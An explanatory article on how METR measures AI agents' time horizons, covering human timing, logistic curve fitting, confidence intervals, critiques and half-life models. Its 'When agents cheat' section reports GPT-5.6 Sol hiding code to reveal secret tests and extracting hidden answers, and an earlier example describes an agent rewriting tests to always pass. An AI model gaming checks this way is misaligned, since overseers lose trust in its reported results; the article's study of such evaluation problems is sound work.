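Each task has written instructions, any starting files and a program that scores the result. A task also has to be a single piece of work, so an agent can't lengthen its horizon by doing more short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve one each and finish in an hour. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

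### Timing the professionals

METR pays contractors to attempt the tasks. The contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The original study used over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

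METR times its shortest and longest tasks differently from the rest. The contractors' usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too much error for a two-second task, so METR's own staff do the SWAA tasks in a web app that starts the clock after the general instructions. On RE-Bench, contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked seven to nine hours.

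For other tasks, METR typically has about four attempts. It discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root:

human time = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose four contractors try to repair the reporting software from the earlier example. Three succeed, in 3 hours 20 minutes, 5 hours and 7 hours 30 minutes, and the fourth gives up after 6 hours. The human time is the geometric mean of the three successful times, which is the cube root of their product (125), or 5 hours. Their ordinary average would be about 5 hours 17 minutes.

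METR uses the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by ratios. In the example, the slowest contractor took one and a half times as long as the middle one, who took one and a half times as long as the fastest, so the geometric mean equals the middle time. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

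### A newcomer's time

The contractors have never seen the project before. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would take to do similar work in their own job.

In an experiment with real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. At those ratios, someone who maintained the reporting software could do the five-hour repair in 17 minutes to an hour. But the range comes from only four problems, and the contractor's solution to one of them wasn't good enough to accept without changes.

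The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The simplest problem for the maintainers was to write comments in ten files, which took them about 5 minutes. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and three models from 2024 never managed it in 30 attempts. Their failure would be surprising on a 5-minute task but not on a 93-minute one, which was too long for them to complete consistently. A company considering an agent for an experienced employee's work should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than METR's.

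Some of the recorded time isn't spent on the task itself. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

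Even an accurate human time can be a poor guide to how hard a particular task is for an AI agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the report's name from the question. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original task, o1 often searched for the name given in the question, which didn't quite match the report's real name, and then guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely and found the report more often.

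### Tasks with estimated times

METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead. It timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with about four-fifths of the shorter tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the horizons of the latest models literally.

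METR checked the estimates against tasks that also had timings. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32. A single timed attempt is only slightly more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of about three. METR's model of the errors implies that averaging the times of three people who succeed would bring 80% of the resulting human times within a factor of 1.8.

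METR thinks the lengths of most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates, since a task can rank among the longest either because it is long or because somebody overestimated it. This would inflate the horizons of the best models, which depend most on those tasks. METR calculated that correcting for errors in task length might reduce the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then about 12 hours, by 25–40%, but it is very unsure of this figure and can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced the horizons of recent models by only 10–15%, which suggests that their long horizons aren't due to a few extreme overestimates.

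The suite also has too few tasks that are hard enough for the strongest models. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's later evaluations.

### What happens to failed attempts

In the original study, contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who fail have often run into difficulties that would have slowed them down. In the reporting-software example, the fourth contractor gave up after 6 hours. If finishing would have taken that person 12 hours, the human time for all four would be about 6 hours 13 minutes instead of 5 hours, and any agent that completed the repair would get credit for a harder task.

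METR left out the failures partly because many of them had causes that don't apply to agents. Some contractors lacked the expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they got bored or someone interrupted them. The pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But METR accepts that leaving out failures biases the times downwards, especially on long tasks, where the success rate is often below 50%.

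If METR scored the contractors the way it scores agents, their 50% time horizon would be about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them to work for up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low because the contractors had an incentive to give up and move on to a better-paid task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the contractors' record, though imperfect, is still a better standard than a fixed success rate, because people also become less reliable on longer tasks. That is a reasonable argument for publishing human success rates alongside the agents', but it doesn't show that an agent with a two-hour horizon is more capable than the contractors, because the agent had no such incentive to give up.

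### How much the errors matter

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, recalculated the horizons treating the human times as inexact. It accounted for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task and the use of estimates.

Uncertainty about the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, presumably because many of the errors on individual tasks cancel out across the suite. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, so a five-hour horizon would become roughly 6.4 to 7.4 hours.

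A systematic error has a larger effect because it makes all the task times too long or all of them too short. If all the times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 hours 10 minutes to 11 hours 30 minutes.

But the doubling time, which is how long the longest measured horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that scales all the human times by the same factor can't change it. For example, if the longest horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours, it has doubled twice. If all the human times were twice as long as they should have been, the true rise was from 30 minutes to 2 hours, which is still two doublings.

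An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, and a task they finished in 4 hours would take a typical contractor 8. Progress that METR measured as a rise from 1 hour to 4, or two doublings, would then be a rise from 1 hour to 8, or three doublings, and AI would be improving faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data.

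METR argues that an error of this kind wouldn't affect the doubling time much because its tasks vary so widely in length. The longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a difference of about 13 doublings. If the times for the longest tasks were off by a factor of two relative to those for the shortest, that difference would change by only one doubling.

This is a good defence of the trend since 2019 but a weaker one of recent progress. A rise from 2 hours to 16 is only three doublings, so one more or one fewer would change the doubling time considerably. METR's note on limitations mentions a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher. Because most of the longer tasks have no timings, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

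### The case against the METR graph

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too flawed to support meaningful conclusions about AI progress. HCAST recruited its contractors mainly through METR employees' professional networks and used about three successful attempts per task. Witkin objects that such a small and unrepresentative group can't stand for software engineers in general, let alone for "humans". METR agrees that the choice of people matters and says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The objection is a good reason to describe the figures as contractors' times, but by itself it is a weaker reason to doubt the doubling time, which would stay the same if other people were faster or slower by a constant factor.

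Witkin also criticises the pay. Contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. The speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin argues that most people would have earned more by working slowly. METR describes an incentive to give up early on tasks that were going badly, which would have the opposite effect. Fewer slow successes would remain in the data, and the human times would be too short. Neither Witkin nor METR measures how much either incentive affected the times.

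METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks and the agents' attempts while keeping the human times fixed. Witkin points out that this leaves out the uncertainty about the human times, which he expects to be enormous. He is largely right about individual tasks, given how much people's times vary, but ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by only 14%. That figure doesn't account for any bias shared by all the contractors, which could produce the much larger shifts that ErnestScribbler found for systematic errors.

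Witkin disputes the trend, arguing that the errors aren't the same for all tasks. He suggests that people with the right expertise might finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones only slightly faster. The long and short tasks would then be closer together in length, and AI progress would be slower than METR reports. If METR had instead timed stronger people on the harder tasks, progress would be faster than it reports.

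The comparison with METR's maintainers doesn't clearly support this part of Witkin's argument, though he cites it as evidence that the times are inflated. Contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers on three problems that the maintainers fixed in 5 minutes, but only about 5.5 times as long on a longer problem that took a maintainer 20 minutes. But four problems are too few to show a pattern, and all were far shorter than the tasks that matter most for recent models.

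Other criticisms concern the tasks. *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which contained the best models' horizons in 2025. Because the tasks' topics are public, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the noise in current measurements doesn't undermine the exponential trend, which covers six years and also appears in other datasets.

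Witkin also objects that about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5–10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the recalculation left out RE-Bench, on which that model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR's count of public tasks is lower than Witkin's, so its check may not have removed every task whose solution a model could have seen.

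METR didn't comment on Witkin's article before publication. In its own note on limitations, METR accepts that individual horizons are imprecise but stands by the long-run trend. In the comments at Transformer, which published the article, a reader argued that the graph contains some information, so ignoring it can't be right. Witkin answered that the data do show AI improving at software engineering, which nobody doubts, but are too noisy to show how much or how fast.

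The reader also suggested that Witkin predict how long a different group of people would take if they had different incentives, so that METR or another research group could test the prediction. The long tasks for which METR has only estimates would be the most useful to test. If the new group were faster by the same factor on tasks of every length, METR's horizons would be too long but its doubling time would be right. If they were much faster only on the long tasks, Witkin would be right that METR had overstated the speed of progress.

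## Calculating a time horizon from agent runs

Once METR has a human time for each task, it runs an agent on the same tasks and scores every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50% or 80%.

### Running and scoring the agent

METR begins with a small development set of tasks that don't count towards the result. Its staff use this set to choose a scaffold, such as Claude Code, Codex or ReAct (a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting), and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. If they made these adjustments on the test tasks, the agent would probably look better than it would on new tasks.

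The choice of scaffold can affect the score. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the enlarged task suite, the move barely changed the horizons of the three models METR ran on both. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 116 to 119 minutes. But on the older tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better.

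In the main test, METR starts six independent runs on each task, though its March 2026 note on the data gives eight as typical. The agent works without human help until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the result. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, rather than the day it could take in theory, because the software breaks or tasks need repair. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens, since an agent that ran out might have succeeded with more.

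The scoring program can't always distinguish a legitimate solution from a trick, so METR reviews suspicious runs before it calculates a time horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag some runs, and staff flag others. Several people then decide whether to change the scores.

Suppose METR used the reporting-software repair as a task. In six runs, the agent repairs the fault four times, fails once, and in the remaining run rewrites the tests so that they always pass. The program would record five successes, but the review would reduce that to four, a success rate of 67%.

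### The logistic curve

METR fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result. For each agent, the curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The symbols mean the following:

- p is the probability that the agent completes a task.
- t is the task's human time, here in minutes.
- p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. If p is 80%, the odds are 4, because the agent succeeds four times for every failure. The formula uses the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds.
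- log₂(t) is the number of times one minute must double to reach t. It is 0 for a one-minute task, 1 for two minutes and 3 for eight.
- α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task.
- β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. The larger it is, the more sharply success drops as tasks get longer.

METR fits α and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable.

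Tasks in the same family resemble each other, so an agent that is good at one is likely to be good at the rest. To stop large families from dominating the result, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts 4 times as much as a task that is alone in its family, rather than 16 times. METR found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

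### The 50% and 80% horizons

At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The formula then becomes 0 = α − β log₂(t), which gives

log₂(t₅₀) = α/β

At 80% the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so

log₂(t₈₀) = (α − 1.386)/β

The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by 1.386/β doublings, or a factor of 2^(1.386/β). That factor is 2.6 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.4.

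tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, a difference of 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.57. Each doubling of human time cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. Since log₂(137) is 7.1, α is 0.57 × 7.1, or about 4. These values fix the rest of the curve:

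| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 5 hours | 34% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

On this curve, GPT-5 would have had about a one-in-three chance of completing the five-hour software repair, if the repair were typical of METR's five-hour tasks. It would also have failed a third of one-hour tasks, so its horizon of over two hours didn't mean it could complete them reliably.

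The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so running an agent again on a task it failed won't always help. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the results of 26 AI models. If a model's runs on a task were independent and succeeded at the rates the curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. METR therefore learns less from repeating a task than from adding a new one.

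### What the hours refer to

The formula for a time horizon doesn't include the agent's own running time, though people often mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can work alone. For example, 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes METR's test as measuring how many hours an agent can keep working without human intervention. According to METR, when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people because they write code more quickly, look up fewer things and often produce a working program in one attempt.

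### Confidence intervals

METR's intervals show how much a horizon might change if the suite had contained other tasks of the same kind. METR can't build hundreds of new suites, so it simulates them with a method called the bootstrap. It draws task families at random from its suite, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The same family, task or run can be drawn several times or not at all. METR then fits the curve to the resulting data, records the horizon and repeats the process many times. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of these horizons.

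GPT-5's original interval ran from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes, roughly a factor of two on either side of the estimate. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. The new estimate was still inside the original interval.

The intervals are less useful for comparing two agents. Because both attempt the same tasks, a selection of tasks that happens to raise one agent's estimate will often raise the other's, so the estimates share much of their uncertainty. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two agents are equally capable.

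For the strongest agents, the interval's upper limit is much further from the estimate than its lower limit. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results show where the model's success rate would fall. METR reduced this uncertainty by adding long tasks in January 2026, which lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

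Short tasks pose a problem at the other end of the curve. A company might well want to know the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. The odds at 99% are 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.595, so GPT-5's curve would put that horizon 8.1 doublings below 2 hours 17 minutes, at about half a minute.

METR doesn't report time horizons at success rates as high as 99% because this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to design such tasks and time people on them. Small faults would also heavily affect the result. At a 99% success rate, an agent may fail only one task in a hundred, so one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures allowed. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but it has not measured them.

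### Problems with the slope

The 50% horizon depends on the agent's results on tasks of every length, so it can be shorter than tasks the agent completes more than half the time. *how to game the metr plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of one-to-two-hour tasks, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the estimate. The 60% had a margin of error of 15 points, so the true rate could have been below half. Even so, the example is a good reason to look at an agent's success rates by task length as well as its horizon.

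Failures on very easy tasks lower the 80% horizon but, surprisingly, can raise a strong agent's 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, and the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If an agent fails a few of these tasks, the procedure makes the curve shallower to reduce the penalty. The shallower curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length, but can fall to 50% at a longer one.

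METR demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR had also made its curves too shallow by mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its calculation penalised large values of β. Statisticians use this technique, called regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates. The penalty reduced the 50% horizons of weak models and increased those of strong ones. When METR corrected the mistake, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The January figure of 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 predates the correction.

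Using the same β for every agent and letting only α vary makes the slope less sensitive to a few results. METR tested this by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the remaining results and predicting how the agent would do on the missing family. Sharing the slope gave the best predictions of all the methods METR tried, which suggests that the differences between agents' separately fitted slopes are mostly noise.

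Based on METR's published figures, a shared slope would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raise its 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes. METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and simple averages that assume no curve shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most results stayed within METR's confidence intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

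Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, uses a model that estimates the difficulty of each task to argue that the 80% figures are wrong by an order of magnitude, far more than the factor of two in METR's own checks. Both analyses suggest treating an 80% horizon with caution, even though a company deciding what to delegate would probably find it more useful than the 50% figure.

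### Does each doubling make a task equally harder?

In every curve based on METR's formula, doubling the human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 by reanalysing METR's data. They used METR's shared-slope curve as their baseline because it was more accurate than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

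Their first alternative replaces log₂(t) with a flexible function f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. It can rise quickly in one range of human times and slowly in another, but it can never fall. Nguyen and Fithian use the same f for all 26 models. METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each model, but this did not improve on the shared slope, probably because one model has too few results to determine a flexible curve.

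The second alternative also estimates a hidden difficulty for each task. Two tasks may both take people five hours, but if nearly every AI model completes one and fails the other, the second is evidently harder for AI. The statistical model treats a task's difficulty as the sum of three parts: the typical difficulty of tasks that take people that long, an amount shared by its task family, and an amount specific to the task. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs by the same AI on the same task to end the same way. To predict success at a given human time, it averages over the range of difficulties among tasks of that length.

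In both versions, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. The horizon is the human time at which a task's difficulty matches an agent's ability, so in that range a small gain in ability increases the horizon a lot.

This makes a tenfold gain in time horizon easier, as an example with invented numbers shows. If β is 0.57 and difficulty rises steadily with task length, an agent with a 30-minute horizon would complete about 13% of five-hour tasks, and it would have to raise that to 50% to reach a five-hour horizon. If 30-minute tasks are instead only 0.4 log-odds harder than 3-minute tasks, an agent with a 3-minute horizon would already complete 40% of the 30-minute tasks, and raising that to 50% would give it a 30-minute horizon.

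The real data show the same thing on a smaller scale. According to Nguyen and Fithian, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar predicted success rates at every task length. Much of the apparent progress between them comes from the flat stretch.

To find out whether their curves predict better, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They predicted the results on each group in turn, using curves fitted to the other four. They used four scores, two for the predicted probabilities and two for the 50% and 80% horizons. For example, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, so predicting an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the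 tasks, for a total of 12 measures.

Both alternatives had better average scores than the baseline on all 12. The improvement was small, and the differences for individual AIs are charted in thousandths of a point. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual AIs the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest AIs, all three curves nearly coincide. The reanalysis therefore changes the time horizons of earlier AIs more than those of recent ones.

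Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also offers some support for METR's simpler method. They took the ability score, α, that their second model gave each AI and rescaled it to compare with METR's horizons. The two matched almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons matched the second model's horizons less closely. METR's formula seems to measure general ability on the suite very well, even where its conversion of that ability into minutes is unreliable.

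Nobody knows whether the steady relationship continues beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks. Future gains in the horizon would overstate gains in ability if the relationship has another flat stretch there, and understate them if it has a steep one.

### When agents cheat

Fitting a better curve can't correct wrongly scored results. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated before its release in June 2026, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

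On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends entirely on extending the curve far beyond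 the data.

Neither rule measures what the model could have done honestly. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times, with two honest successes, one honest failure and three runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure and 83% if it counts as success. Leaving out the three runs would give 67%, but this assumes that without cheating the agent would have done as well in those runs as in the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 67% is too high.

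Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of these rules for a company that wants to delegate work, because a repair that passes the tests without fixing the problem is no use to it. However, the resulting time horizon may understate the capability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved. Closing the loophole and running the task again is a more direct remedy, although the model may find another loophole.

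Any cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success, which makes the horizon too long. This may matter less for newer models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Publishing the horizon under both rules, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much the result depends on the cheating that reviewers found.

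## Why success falls as tasks get longer

METR's curves show how far an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. If so, a single error rate would predict an agent's success on tasks of any length, and perhaps how often a person would have to step in.

### Independent steps

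Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent of each other,

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable on each step would complete 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

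n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If an agent is 99% reliable on each step, its success rate falls to 50% at about 69 steps. If it is 99.9% reliable, that happens at about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show this improvement as less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing while models are quickly becoming able to complete longer tasks.

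### The half-life model

Because the size of a step is arbitrary, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses human time instead. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life:

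chance of success = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

An agent with a half-life of 5 hours would have these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% |
| 20 hours | 6% |

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

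Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as the logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### From a horizon to a number of interventions

The half-life model also allows a rough estimate of how much help an agent would need on a job that is too long for it. If someone repaired each failure and the agent carried on, the average number of failures would be

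average failures = ln(2) × t/T₅₀ ≈ 0.69 × t/T₅₀

Under the model, an agent with a 5-hour half-life would fail about 2.8 times on average during a 20-hour job. It would complete 6% of such jobs with no repairs (TCR@0), 48% with at most two (TCR@2) and 94% with at most five (TCR@5), where TCR@k is the completion rate with at most k interventions.

Ord doesn't make this conversion, which needs several assumptions beyond a constant failure rate:

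- The job resembles the tasks used to measure the horizon, and its human time is a newcomer's time, like METR's.
- Someone notices each failure as soon as it happens and repairs it with one intervention.
- The repair leaves the earlier work intact and does none of the remaining work.
- The agent resumes with the same failure rate as before.

The estimate also covers only repairs. An agent with a 5-hour half-life would average 0.7 failures on the five-hour reporting-software job. The record of that job shows ten interventions, but six of them were approvals and answers. The estimate is better suited to comparing the likely burden of jobs of different lengths than to predicting the total number of interventions in a log.

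### Testing the predicted 80% horizons

Under the half-life model, every agent's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or about 17–25% as long. The following table compares the model's predictions with METR's figures for four AI models. The GPT-5 figures are the ones tdo relayed, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

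| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from half-life | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | A little over 1 hour |

All four predicted 80% horizons are longer than METR's figures, but those figures depend partly on how METR fitted its logistic curves. The figures in the first three rows predate METR's correction of a mistake that made the curves too shallow and so shortened the 80% horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 minutes for the 80% horizon. That 80% horizon is slightly longer than the half-life model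 predicts. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted the original GPT-5 results and got a slope that puts the 80% horizon at 29% of the 50% horizon, close to the predicted 32%.

The discrepancy for Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss because its figures already include the correction. Even with the shared slope that METR found most accurate, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, while the curve gives 1 hour 35 minutes. In Zhao's analysis of the newer task suite, nine of the ten strongest AI models had an 80% horizon no more than a quarter as long as their 50% horizon. The half-life model therefore seems to overestimate how reliable most recent AI models are on shorter tasks, though the size of the error is uncertain.

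### Differences between tasks

Repeated runs are a stronger test. METR found that GPT-5 had the same result on every run for about two-thirds of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It solved about half of those tasks every time and failed the rest every time.

If GPT-5 had the same failure rate per minute on every task, it would succeed half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and six runs on such a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. For tasks of 90 minutes or 3 hours, where the odds are less even, all six runs would still agree on no more than about 7% of them, far below the observed two-thirds. Some two-hour tasks were evidently easy for GPT-5 and others nearly impossible, a difference that a single failure rate per minute can't represent.

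Runs might also agree because they share something other than the task, such as a fault in the test software on a particular day. Zhao found no clear sign that runs METR launched together agreed more often than runs it launched at different times, but this comparison would probably have missed a modest effect.

Differences between tasks can also explain why the predicted 80% horizons are too long. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours:

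| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 63% | 97% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 3 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 16 hours | Almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of 3 hours. From that, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the true figure is 40 minutes. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to fall with time, from 27% in the first hour to about 4% an hour between 8 and 16 hours, because the longer tasks that the agent completes are nearly all easy ones.

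The same differences make the estimate of interventions less reliable. For an agent with a 3-hour horizon, the formula predicts 4.6 failures on a 20-hour job. But the agent would average about 14 failures if the job were hard and 0.9 if it were easy, so a company that planned for four or five repairs would be wrong in both cases.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

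chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

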